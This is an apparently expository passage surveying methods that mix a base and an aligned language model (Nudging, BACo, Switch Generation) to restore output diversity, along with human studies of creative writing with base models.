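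These results support the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it the style and format of an assistant. Lin and colleagues trace the hypothesis to LIMA, an earlier study that trained a good assistant on only 1,000 examples.

This agreement is weak evidence about diversity because it compares ranks, not probabilities. In the earlier mixing example, both models ranked Maine first, so Lin and colleagues' method would count a match, even though the base model's draws repeated far less often. Turn-taking needs shared first choices so that each model can continue the other's text, and it needs the base model's wider distribution for variety.

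How often the two models agree depends on the kind of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the measurement on reasoning and maths problems. After fine-tuning on worked examples, 78.9 percent of the trained model's tokens were still the base model's first choice, and 5.5 percent fell outside its top three. After a form of reinforcement learning, the figures were 95.1 percent and 0.2 percent.

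Two papers question the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the superficial part of what alignment had changed. The model became safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the aligned model on school maths and on questions that invite misconceptions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggested. If so, switching to the base model in the middle of a calculation could harm the reasoning as well as change the style.

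### Nudging a base model where it is uncertain

A system can't compare the base model's choices with a finished aligned answer while it is still writing that answer. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *Nudging* that the base model's uncertainty is a good substitute for this comparison. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models on school maths problems. When the base model's top token had a probability below 10 percent, the two models' first choices differed more than 90 percent of the time.

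The base model's top probability was below 50 percent at only 11 percent of all positions, but these included over 80 percent of the positions where the aligned model's token was outside the base model's top three. A program that checks this probability can therefore find most of the important disagreements without interrupting generation often.

Fei and colleagues use a much smaller aligned model to make a large base model useful. The base model writes until the probability of its top token drops below a threshold, usually 30 or 40 percent. The aligned model then writes up to 16 tokens. If it finishes the answer within those tokens, the software keeps them all and stops. Otherwise, the software keeps only the first word, and the base model resumes.

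Inserting a whole word from the aligned model, rather than a single token, stops the base model from turning it into a different word. The aligned model often opened maths answers with the token "Sure". When the software inserted only that token, the base model tended to add "ly", and answers that began with "Surely" were usually worse.

In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 of them get called back, and the question is how many don't make the cut. The Llama 2 base model immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. With nudging, the aligned model supplied "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" a little later. The base model then worked through the problem in steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

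The next table gives the average accuracy on eleven standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, with models released in 2023 and 2024.

| Family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Nudging (large base, small aligned) | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

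The aligned model typically wrote about 10 percent of the tokens. The large base models scored badly on their own partly because they didn't treat the prompt as a question to answer. Given a subtraction problem about apples, the Gemma 2 base model wrote "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on past "Step 80" without solving it.

Nudging sometimes avoided habits that came with alignment. In one test, the model must work out which side of a coin faces up after several people either flip it or leave it alone. The large aligned Llama and Gemma models tended to answer that each side had a 50 percent chance. The nudged Llama model scored 19 points higher than the large aligned Llama model.

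The method did less well with Llama 3, released in 2024. On GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 68.5 percent when nudged by the 8-billion-parameter aligned model, which scored 73.3 percent alone. Alignment evidently changed more than style in this family. Fei and colleagues explain that Meta had trained the aligned Llama 3 models specifically in maths, coding and reasoning, so the small model had abilities that the large base model lacked.

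The aim throughout was quality. Both models always took their most probable token, so the experiments contain no information about diversity.

### Steering only at uncertain points

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, also intervene where the base model is uncertain, but without a second model to generate text. They train a *value model*, which takes a partial answer and predicts the reward the finished answer will receive. At those points, their method uses these predictions to raise or lower the probabilities of the base model's leading candidates. Elsewhere, it samples from the base model as usual.

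One study used two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, to compare several ways of choosing the points at which to intervene. These were choosing points at random, near the start of the answer, where the base model's next-token distribution had high entropy, or where the model's attention reached far back in the text. Choosing by entropy gave the highest rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Intervening near the start was only partly effective.

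Steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens gave the best balance of reward and computation. For strong base models such as Qwen3, steering 20 percent was sometimes enough to match or beat the developer's aligned version. This supports Fei and colleagues' finding that alignment matters most where the base model is uncertain. That is a difficulty for anyone who wants variety, because those are also the points where the base model has several plausible ways to continue.

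### How BACo writes an answer

Under the main rule of BACo, the method that Wang and colleagues designed to raise diversity, the base model writes where it is uncertain, because its uncertainty suggests that several continuations would make sense. The aligned model writes where the base model is confident. Nudging does the opposite, switching to the aligned model when the base model is uncertain.

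The aligned model's turns reduce the number of stray words, even though a confident base model usually has the same first choice. BACo samples at random, so a base model that gives its first choice a 70 percent probability still draws another word three times in ten. An aligned model often gives that choice a higher probability.

The threshold has to be fairly low. Fei and colleagues' figures suggest that if it were 50 percent, the base model would usually do the writing where the two models seriously disagree, and the answer might be little better than the base model's own. In one comparison with 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of 20 percent to match the quality of the aligned model alone.

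The software gives each model the user's request in a suitable format, a chat format for the aligned model and plain text for the base model. It then writes the answer as follows:

1. The aligned model writes the first token.
2. Whenever the previous token completes a word, the router picks the model that will write next. In the middle of a word, the same model continues.
3. The software draws a token at random from the chosen model's next-token distribution.
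4. If that token is the marker that ends an answer, the software checks the aligned model's distribution. It accepts the marker only if ending the answer is the aligned model's most probable choice. Otherwise, it draws again from the same model with the marker excluded.
5. The process repeats until the software accepts an end marker or the answer reaches its maximum length.

Wang and colleagues have the aligned model write the first token, a rule they took from Nudging. The models disagree most at the start, and a bad opening can spoil the rest of the answer. The rule probably reduces variety somewhat, since a single token such as "Sure" might have a weaker form of the effect that a cheerful opening had on Fortier and colleagues' metaphors. Wang and colleagues don't report a version in which the base model writes the first token.

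The word rule prevents malformed words. Even a base model and its aligned version can split text differently around punctuation and rare words, so switching mid-word could produce a fragment that neither model would generate.

The stopping rule is needed because, after a switch, a model may have to continue text that it would have been unlikely to write. The aligned model may then end the answer too early, while the base model may repeat itself or produce an endless list. Requiring that ending the answer be the aligned model's first choice prevents a random draw from stopping it when the aligned model would be more likely to continue.

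### The rules for choosing a model

Some of BACo's rules use probabilities, and others use the kind of word that comes next. The probability rule selects the base model when that model's top token has a probability below the threshold $\gamma$. The aligned model writes everything when $\gamma=0$, while setting $\gamma=1$ has the base model write practically everything after the first token.

The entropy rule gives the turn to the base model if the entropy of its next-token distribution exceeds the threshold:

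$$H = -\sum_i \text{base}(i)\,\log \text{base}(i) > \gamma$$

Entropy depends on the whole distribution, not just the top token's probability. Suppose the base model gives its top token 50 percent. The entropy is 0.69 nats if a single alternative has the other 50 percent, and 2.65 nats if fifty alternatives have 1 percent each. The probability rule treats the two cases alike, but an entropy threshold of 1 would give the base model a turn only in the second.

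Raising $\gamma$ gives the base model more turns under the probability rule but fewer under the entropy rule, even though the paper describes a larger threshold as favouring the base model in general.

Wang and colleagues also tried both rules with the aligned model's uncertainty instead of the base model's, but they worked less well. They suggest that alignment leaves the model with low entropy nearly everywhere, which makes its uncertain points harder to identify. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured part of this effect in the models behind Zephyr, where preference training lowered the average entropy per token by 34 percent, from 1.18 to 0.78 nats. The aligned model's uncertainty still carries some information because much of the entropy remained.

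The punctuation rule gives the turn to the aligned model when its top token is a punctuation mark or a formatting token, such as a line break. The function-word rule does the same for words like "and" and "if", and leaves content words to the base model. Both rules rest on the finding that alignment mostly changes style. If the aligned model controls layout and sentence structure, the base model can vary the subject matter without turning the answer into something like the next post on a forum page.

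The two content rules performed about equally well. The function-word rule needs an extra program to identify parts of speech, so Wang and colleagues used the punctuation rule more often. Neither rule needs the models' probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

BACo can also chain the rules. The router tries them in a fixed order and follows the first one that applies. In the best-performing version, the punctuation rule comes first. If the aligned model's top token is a punctuation mark or line break, the aligned model writes it. Otherwise, the router chooses between the models using the probability rule, which always gives a result.

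The paper's appendix instead says that the base model writes if the next token is not punctuation *or* the base model's top probability is below the threshold. Taken literally, this rule would have the base model write nearly every word at any threshold. The main text and formal algorithm both describe the ordered version.

As a check, Wang and colleagues also built a router that picks a model at random for each word. This closely resembles the arithmetic mixture, which chooses for each token. Random switching increased variety mostly in wording and much less in meaning.

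### One sentence, token by token

Suppose a user asks for a summer trip, and BACo applies the punctuation rule and then the probability rule with a threshold of 30 percent. This example uses invented probabilities.

| Token written | Aligned model's top token | Base model's top probability | Writer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | You | not checked | Aligned | First token |
| could | should | 22% | Base | Below 30% |
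| try | try | 41% | Aligned | Above 30% |
| Dul | the | 6% | Base | Below 30% |
| uth | not checked | not checked | Base | Word unfinished |
| , | , | 18% | Aligned | Punctuation |
| on | on | 38% | Aligned | Above 30% |
| Lake | Lake | 90% | Aligned | Above 30% |
| Superior | Superior | 97% | Aligned | Above 30% |
| . | . | 60% | Aligned | Punctuation |
| end of answer | end of answer | 45% | Aligned | Above 30%, and its top choice |

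The answer reads "You could try Duluth, on Lake Superior." The base model wrote only two of its seven words, but one of them was the destination. The aligned model would most likely have written "the Grand Canyon" instead. After "Duluth", it added a fitting detail about a city it would rarely have suggested.

At the comma, the base model's top probability was below the threshold, so the probability rule alone would have given the base model the turn. It might then have sampled a line break and started a different text. The punctuation rule took precedence, so the sentence continued.

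Running the prompt again would probably produce another destination, since the base model gave its top candidate a probability of only 6 percent. But such a flat distribution can also contain many poor candidates, and neither rule checks the word that the base model draws. The base model could have named a place that doesn't exist or one that is unsuitable for summer. Peeperkorn and colleagues' shortlist would exclude any word to which the aligned model gave a very low probability, but it would also exclude some good suggestions.

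The router needs the base model's probabilities even when the aligned model ends up writing, so a simple implementation runs both models throughout.

### Why the base model writes mostly at the start

Wang and colleagues tracked which model wrote each token as their best version of BACo handled conversations, short prompts with many valid answers, and long stories. In all three, the base model's share of the text and the number of switches between models were highest near the beginning and then declined.

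The rules don't depend on position in the answer, so the pattern must come from the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model becomes more confident as the context grows. This fits Yang, Li and Holtzman's finding that the branching factor falls during an answer in both base and aligned models. The base model gets fewer turns as its top probability exceeds the threshold more often.

This pattern suits a story, which can begin with any character or setting but then has to stay consistent with them. It also puts the base model's contribution near the start, where alignment narrows the answers most. It is less suitable for lists, because someone who asks for ten holiday ideas wants the tenth to be as surprising as the first, but by then the aligned model may be writing nearly everything. Wang and colleagues propose varying the threshold with the position in the answer but haven't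 yet tested this.

### Answers that end too soon

Settings that strongly favour diversity make BACo more likely to stop early. In one set of ten answers to a request for a joke, one was only "Here's one for ya." Another was a complete joke about eggs and household appliances.

Wang and colleagues explain that the router switched models after "ya." and that the model taking over couldn't continue coherently. The informal phrase had put it in an unfamiliar context, where ending the answer became the most likely continuation. The stopping rule can't prevent this, because it blocks an ending only when the aligned model ranks another continuation higher. Here the aligned model must have ranked ending first, or the software would have drawn again.

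They also show how one story changes with the threshold. The prompt asked for five sentences about a girl and her dog. This time the models always took their most probable token, and the router used only the probability rule.

| Threshold | Length in tokens | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (aligned only) | 146 | The girl and dog go home with happy memories |
| 0.1 | 150 | The girl hugs the dog under the stars |
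| 0.3 | 85 | The girl decides to join a man's ball game |
| 0.6 | 59 | A boy is playing with a ball |
| 0.9 | 45 | The girl and dog go to the park |
| 1 (base only) | 46 | The girl and dog play with a ball |

At thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, the story breaks off before anything happens. The base model's story is also short and plain, so some of the shortening comes from giving the base model more turns. At a threshold of 0.1, the story is as long and detailed as the aligned model's, but it is about a girl named Sarah on a porch instead of Lily in the woods.

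An early stop does less harm than a page of repetition or text on an unrelated topic. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting truncated answers by their length and generating them again, which takes little compute because the discarded text is short. A length check works for stories and jokes, but not when the user asked for a single word, because a complete answer is then also short. Anyone comparing settings should also run this check before measuring diversity, because fragments differ from complete answers and may count as variety.

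### How Switch Generation trains its router

BACo uses hand-written rules to switch between models. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead train a language model to choose which model writes next. Their method, Switch Generation, alternates between *checkpoints*, versions of one model saved at different stages of training. The main experiments use three 8-billion-parameter checkpoints from 2024: the Llama 3.1 base model, an instruction-tuned version, and the fully aligned Tülu 3 model.

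Each turn lasts 50 tokens, or very roughly 35 to 40 English words. Feng and colleagues prefer segments to single tokens because a model can then write a complete idea and the router runs less often. Their answers are at most 512 tokens long, so the router makes about ten choices per answer instead of several hundred.

The router starts as a copy of the aligned model and learns from examples of good choices. To create an example, the software generates part of an answer to a prompt, switching among the three checkpoints at random and stopping somewhere between 10 and 90 percent of the maximum length. Each checkpoint then generates its own version of the next segment.

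The software now has three partial answers that differ only in their last segment. It completes each of them 32 times, again switching at random, and scores the finished answers with the test that belongs to the task, such as whether a maths answer is correct. The value of choosing checkpoint $i$ is the average score:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32}\text{score}(\text{answer}_{i,j})$$

The checkpoint with the highest average becomes the correct choice for that prompt and partial answer. Feng and colleagues collect 10,000 such examples per task, which requires generating nearly a million answers with three checkpoints and 32 completions each.

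Single examples are still unreliable. If about 45 percent of answers are right and the rest are wrong, the standard error of an average over 32 answers is about 9 percentage points. When the checkpoints' true values differ by only two or three points, chance will often determine which one scores highest. The router therefore has to learn the underlying pattern from thousands of noisy labels.

The training labels also assume that the models will switch at random after the next segment, whereas in use the trained router chooses which model writes each later segment. A segment from the base model might look risky in training because the aligned model may not follow it, yet be a good choice with a competent router.

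The router reads the prompt and the text so far, with labels showing which checkpoint wrote each part. It gives each checkpoint a probability, and the software then applies nucleus sampling with a threshold of 70 percent. If the probabilities were 60, 25 and 15 percent, the software would drop the least likely checkpoint and sample from the other two, picking the most likely one about 71 percent of the time. The same prompt can therefore lead to a different sequence of checkpoints on different runs.

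By default, the aligned model writes the first and last segments. This makes the method poorly suited to regaining variety in short answers. An answer of fewer than 50 tokens contains no base-model text, and in a longer one, the aligned model will usually have named the destination or introduced the main character before the base model writes anything. In BACo, by contrast, the base model can take over as early as the second word.

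Feng and colleagues tested the segment length and the router's training on five tasks. The table gives their scores, where higher is better.

| Version | TruthfulQA | Pluralism | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained router, 50 tokens | 39.2 | 53.2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 37.7 |
| Trained router, 100 tokens | 30.3 | 53.3 | 44.7 | 40.4 | 32.0 |
| Trained router, 20 tokens | 32.6 | 56.8 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 31.8 |
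| Trained router, 10 tokens | 31.0 | 54.5 | 51.4 | 48.7 | 32.8 |
| Untrained router | 31.1 | 53.1 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 32.1 |
| Random choice | 27.1 | 54.8 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 27.9 |

Segments of 50 tokens worked best on four of the five tasks, usually by a wide margin. On the pluralism task, which concerns differing human values and perspectives, 20-token segments worked best. Choosing between the models at random also beat the trained router on this task by 1.6 points, although the paper states that training helped on all five. The pluralism task comes closest of the five to asking for varied answers, but it doesn't measure how much repeated answers differ.

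Feng and colleagues also had GPT-4o label what each segment contributed. The base model most often recalled knowledge, and the aligned model most often did the reasoning. They report that the router uses helpful sequences of checkpoints more often than unhelpful ones, but the relationship is very weak, with helpfulness explaining less than 2 percent of the variation in how often the router used a sequence.

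### Fixed rules or a trained router?

A trained router can learn patterns that a rule about punctuation or probability would miss, such as when an answer needs a fact rather than another step of reasoning. On most of Feng and colleagues' tasks, the trained router did clearly better than choosing at random. Those tasks mostly have a score for each answer, which makes it possible to tell which checkpoint should have written a segment.

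A single answer can't be scored for diversity, because measuring diversity takes a group of complete answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for avoiding trained routers. If Switch Generation replaced each scored answer with a group of ten, it would need nearly ten million answers per task instead of about a million.

They also point out that diversity has no single measure to train on, and that training on several at once could give the router conflicting training signals. Finally, the simple rules already worked well, so they left trained routers for later research.

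A router trained only to raise quality might undo the benefit of including a base model. *Collab* (2025) selects among several aligned models to produce better answers, not more varied ones. For every token, it chooses the model that it estimates will lead to the highest long-run reward. If the pool included a base model, such a router would favor the Grand Canyon over the base model's suggestion of Duluth if the Grand Canyon had a slightly higher estimated reward.

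Fixed rules also let the user change the balance at any time. Moving BACo's threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 requires no training, so the same pair of models can serve users who want a reliable answer and users who want unusual ones. Switch Generation's router, by contrast, learns one balance from the scores in its training data.

Wang and colleagues tried using another capable aligned model as the router, giving it detailed instructions and examples instead of training it. At each point, the model decided whether the text had room to diverge and whether the base model's proposed word was acceptable, which the threshold rules do not check. It still performed worse than those simple rules and took much more computation.

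## Does a base model help with creative writing and generating ideas?

An automatic score can show that ten stories differ, but not that a reader would find any of them original, so evidence on creative work has to come mainly from people. Only a few experiments have involved human writers or raters. The earliest work, from 2023 and 2024, used models now long out of date.

### Essays written with a base model

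Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers to produce opinion essays of about 300 words on topics such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with davinci, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and one with text-davinci-003, a model trained on human feedback. The result was 100 essays of each kind, ten on each of ten topics.

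When writers pressed the Tab key, the model offered five continuations of their text, which they could accept, edit or reject. This setup suits a base model because it involves no instructions. With either model, writers accepted about 70 percent of the suggestions, and the model wrote roughly a third of the essay.

To compare the ideas, Padmakumar and He had another language model list each essay's key points, then measured how much the lists on the same topic overlapped in wording. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with the base model and 0.166 with the feedback-trained model. By one count, 94 percent of the key points were distinct in essays written alone, 93 percent with the base model and 88 percent with the feedback-trained model. Only the feedback-trained model's results differed significantly from those for writing alone.

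The extra similarity came from the text the model contributed. The feedback-trained model's five suggestions were more similar to one another than the base model's were (0.20 versus 0.11), while the passages writers typed themselves were about equally varied with either model.

These differences are small, and essays written with the base model were still slightly less varied than those written without help. The experiment suggests that a base model only slightly reduces variety across a group of human writers, but it does not suggest that the model gives them new ideas. The main results include no ratings of the essays' quality.

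*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models without human partners. Each model invented 100 customers and their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35 and nearly all women, and they covered only six personality types. Nearly all their reviews were glowing.

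In another test, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between texts was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the aligned model, and the aligned model's texts fell into four clusters. When Mohammadi added "She was not" to an aligned answer to divert it, the model soon returned to one of its usual descriptions.

Mohammadi uses "creativity" to mean variety in wording and meaning, so these results don't measure whether anyone would enjoy the base model's text. Varied output also isn't necessarily representative, since about 80 percent of the customers the base model generated were men.

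### Picking numbers and playing games

Later work repeated the comparison with newer models and added human judgments. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models from 2024 against four aligned versions of each. One was Meta's Instruct model. The other three came from the Tülu 3 project: one with instruction tuning only, one with preference training, and one with the full training recipe.

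They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, a task with no best answer, until they had 1,500 valid replies. Every aligned model strongly favoured 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but spread their choices far more evenly. On a standard measure of distance from an even spread, the aligned models scored roughly ten or more times as high as the base models. The 70-billion-parameter models, including the base model, were less even than the smaller ones.

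Similarly, many answers are about equally good when someone asks for one holiday idea or one name for a character, so an answer isn't better just because a model nearly always gives it.

Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. For the smaller aligned models, West and Potts raised it, sometimes as high as 3.0, until the next-token distribution had at least as much entropy as the base model's. The numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, and much of the added randomness produced replies that weren't valid numbers.

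Asking for ten numbers in one reply made the aligned models look better. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu models spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeated number, which truly random draws produce only about once in 650 tries. The most common result for both the base models and random draws was three repeats.

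This suggests a simple alternative for someone who wants a list of ideas, which is to keep an aligned model's earlier suggestions in its context so that it can avoid repeating them. The later suggestions may still be unoriginal.

In the next test, being predictable was a disadvantage. The models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities for the next move and always played the move that beats the most likely one. They also played hide-and-seek, where the program searched the place the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

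| Llama 3.1 version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | -21.6 | -15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, instruction tuning only | -25.4 | -21.3 | -18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, preference training | -34.9 | -34.0 | -50.0 | -30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | -40.1 | -33.6 | -55.2 | -33.6 |
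| Meta's Instruct | -36.9 | -50.1 | -13.0 | -38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, though it fell well short of random play. Instruction tuning alone lowered the score by only four to six points in rock-paper-scissors but by about 50 in hide-and-seek. The aligned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to human overconfidence.

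These games test unpredictability on its own, but creative writing requires more than unpredictability, since a program can draw random numbers perfectly without being able to write a line of verse.

### Original poems and pleasant poems

For the poetry test, West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on everyday topics. They then ran contests on four of the topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each contest had fifteen poems, five each from the base model, Meta's Instruct model and the fully trained Tülu model.

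People recruited online compared the poems in pairs. In separate tasks, raters chose which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. There were twelve contests, four for each question, with 60 comparisons in each. A statistical model turned the comparisons into rankings. The next table shows how many of the four contests each model won on each question.

| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
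|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The winning base poem about coffee describes how adenosine and caffeine act on the brain's receptors. By contrast, three of the five coffee poems from Meta's aligned model open with "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two share a different opening line. All five of the aligned model's poems about sleep begin with "Softly".

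Raters recognised originality but didn't tend to prefer it. The correlation between the originality and preference rankings was -0.08, compared with 0.34 between pleasantness and preference. The median base poem ranked between tenth and eleventh out of fifteen for preference. West and Potts suggest that the preference for pleasantness could explain why alignment produces pleasant verse, since developers train models on what people prefer.

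The study covered only four topics, and each poem took part in only about eight comparisons per contest. If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four contests about once in 81 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but it is weak evidence of how large the difference is. The contests also excluded any attempt that wasn't four lines long, so the results don't count failures that someone using a base model would have to discard.

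If a base model writes the first drafts, the results suggest generating several and choosing carefully. The base model's best poem was the most original of fifteen, but its typical poem was less popular than the aligned models' poems. Selecting by ordinary preferences might discard that best poem, so it makes sense to select for originality first and polish later.

West and Potts tested each model separately, so they don't show whether an original poem stays original after an aligned model edits it.

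### How people rated BACo's answers

Wang and colleagues asked people to judge text that a base model and an aligned model had written together. They took 20 prompts from WildChat and 20 from NoveltyBench, a collection of simple requests with many valid answers, such as a short poem, a recommendation or the result of a die roll. For each prompt, annotators saw three answers from BACo and three from the aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5, decided which group of three was more diverse, and picked the most creative of the six.

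| | NoveltyBench, aligned | NoveltyBench, BACo | WildChat, aligned | WildChat, BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| More diverse overall | 21.0% | 79.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| More diverse in content | 22.9% | 77.1% | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Most creative answer | 20.4% | 79.6% | 38.2% | 61.8% |

The way Wang and colleagues ran the aligned model explains this large improvement in quality, which would be surprising if it came from letting a base model write part of the text. They adjusted both systems until a reward model scored their answers about equally, at 5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for BACo. In their pilot on WildChat prompts, the aligned model had scored 7.62 at its default settings. The prompts differ, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the aligned model in the human test was clearly not running as it usually does.

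One published example lists a temperature of 1.45, whereas the study usually used 1.0. In it, a 74-year-old user in Corfu wants an email inviting a boyfriend in Munich to visit more often. Two of the aligned model's three emails start well and then turn into strings of unrelated words. Annotators gave those two 2.8 and 3.5, and gave the coherent one 4.5. BACo's three emails were all coherent and scored 4.8, 4.3 and 4.3, so the aligned model's coherent email scored higher than two of them.

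Gibberish also affects the other comparisons. The instructions told annotators to choose the other group if one contained too much gibberish to judge its diversity. The creativity question may have been just as uneven. If all three BACo answers are usable but only one of the three aligned answers is, choosing a usable answer at random will favour BACo 75 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the aligned model's answers broke down, so readers can't remove this effect from the results.

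The four annotators were computer science students familiar with language models. They agreed closely on quality, moderately on creativity, and much less on diversity. With 20 prompts and four annotators, each percentage is based on at most 80 choices. The 61.8 percent creativity result on WildChat therefore has a margin of error of about 11 points, which barely excludes an even split. The true margin is probably wider, because the four annotators judged the same six answers and their choices aren't independent. The 58.4 percent result for content diversity on WildChat could easily be due to chance.

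The ratings are good evidence that BACo is a better way to get varied answers than raising the aligned model's temperature. They don't show that people prefer BACo to an aligned model at normal settings, because the annotators never saw answers from one. The annotators didn't rate the base model's own answers either.

The reward model gave the two sets nearly equal scores, while the annotators' scores for them differed by more than a point on NoveltyBench. The reward model seems to have scored answers that start well and then deteriorate too highly, which is a reason for caution about any diversity method that relies on automatic quality scores alone.

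### Plots and emotions in long stories

Wang and colleagues also tested longer fiction by giving each system a film's title and a sketch of the plot up to its first major turning point, then asking it to finish the story. They used two measures of narrative structure because ordinary diversity scores capture little about how a long plot develops.

The first measure compares where five kinds of turning point fall in each story. If two stories place three of their turning points at the same relative positions, and the other two each come a tenth of the story later in one than in the other, the average difference is 0.04. The diversity score averages this difference over all pairs of stories written from one prompt. The second measure compares how *arousal*, or emotional intensity, changes over the course of each story. A language model scores sentences at regular intervals, and the software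 fits a smooth curve to the scores so that the curves of different stories can be compared.

At similar quality, BACo's stories varied substantially more than the aligned model's on both measures. This matters for fiction because a model could change the names and setting every time but keep the same story structure. Aligned models evidently repeat structure too, and the base model can reduce this repetition even though it writes mainly near the beginning.

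The measures record only when turning points occur, so a murder halfway through one story and a wedding halfway through another would count as the same. Any stories that BACo ended too early could also inflate the scores, because their turning points would fall at odd positions.

Wang and colleagues measured quality in this test by the text's perplexity under the aligned model, so predictable wording scored well, which is a doubtful standard for creative prose. They didn't have people rate the stories because they judged them too long for annotators to compare in groups. The test therefore shows that the story shapes were more varied, but not whether the stories were better.

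### How writers work with base models

Writers who use base models have developed their own methods, mostly without experiments to guide them. To get a sad story about a lighthouse, a writer supplies the start of one, such as a title and an opening paragraph, and lets the model continue, rather than asking for the story directly. The opening sets the genre and voice, so a weak opening tends to produce more weak text.

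In *Creative writing with LLMs, part 2*, a user of open models describes generating a story a couple of hundred tokens at a time and editing the output along the way. The models aren't necessarily base models, but the method is the same. Correcting each passage before generating the next also keeps the model from imitating its earlier errors.

Many writers generate several continuations at each point and keep them all in a branching tree. Loom, a program for writing with GPT-3, grew out of this habit and lets a writer return to an earlier point and follow a different branch. Its creator, quoted in *Multiverse Writing*, calls branching a "great power multiplier" for writing with language models and complains that the game AI Dungeon saved only one version of each story.

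A writer who chooses among five continuations at each of ten points reads 50 short passages but selects one of nearly ten million possible paths. Choosing among 50 finished drafts would take far more reading, and the writer could still have to reject a draft with a good opening because its ending is bad. In a tree, the writer can reject a bad passage before the model builds on it. This method is a tandem model with a person as the selector, and a person can choose for originality even when most readers would prefer something safer.

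*I Am Code* (2023) is a book of poems that three human editors selected from the output of code-davinci-002, a model OpenAI built to write computer code. According to a reader's review, *2024/070* (2024), the editors found the model much less inhibited than OpenAI's chat models and say they didn't edit any of the poems. The publisher's page, Hachette Book Group's *code-davinci-002*, gives the usual temperature as 0.7. This is fairly low, so the poems' strangeness probably came from the model and the prompts, not from added randomness. West and Potts cite the editors' view that newer, more aligned models write worse poems. That opinion is informed, but the editors chose which poems readers would see.

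*First Cloth* (2026), a newer example that adds an aligned model, records the first test of a writing tool called coloom. A person wrote an opening about two figures at a loom, one human and one machine, GPT-4's base model wrote two alternative continuations, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the ending. The base model's most likely first word was "working", at about 15 percent, so most of the probability was spread over other words. The text has only four parts and was written to check that the software worked, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show that the method produces better writing.

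Other writers avoid base models and work on the prompt instead. The essay *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* proposes giving a chat model a full style manual, examples of what to avoid and instructions for generating ideas systematically. These materials take work to prepare, but the approach needs only one model.

### The test that nobody seems to have run

Recent studies of writers provide little evidence about which approach is better. Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *From Pen to Prompt*, interviewed 18 creative writers and watched them work, to learn why some choose to use AI. *Material for Thought* (2026) presents a different program, also called Loom, in which an author sets up characters and goals, disturbs the story as it unfolds, partly to counter the model's tendency to converge, and compares the resulting branches side by side. The branching resembles what writers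 do with base models, but the study is about the interface, not the choice of model.

*CoWriter* (2026) tests a system that leads the writing process while involving the user. The system depends on models that follow instructions and use tools. The paper leaves creative writing for later research, noting that creative writers may want less guidance.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) comes closer to answering this question with an experiment on metaphors. Some participants wrote metaphors alone, some received suggestions from an AI system, and others wrote their own metaphor before the AI helped refine it. The last arrangement resembles a base-draft workflow with a person in place of the base model. The conclusion stated in the title is that language models can't reproduce the creativity that comes from differences between people.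 But the experiment varied the AI's role and didn't compare base and aligned models.

No published study seems to have run a controlled test in which a base model drafts stories or poems, an aligned model edits them, and readers compare the results with an aligned model's own work. Base-Refine's results come from training data, and rewriting its emails removed more than half of their added variety. A poem might lose even more, because the aligned model may smooth out the odd images that were the reason for using a base model.

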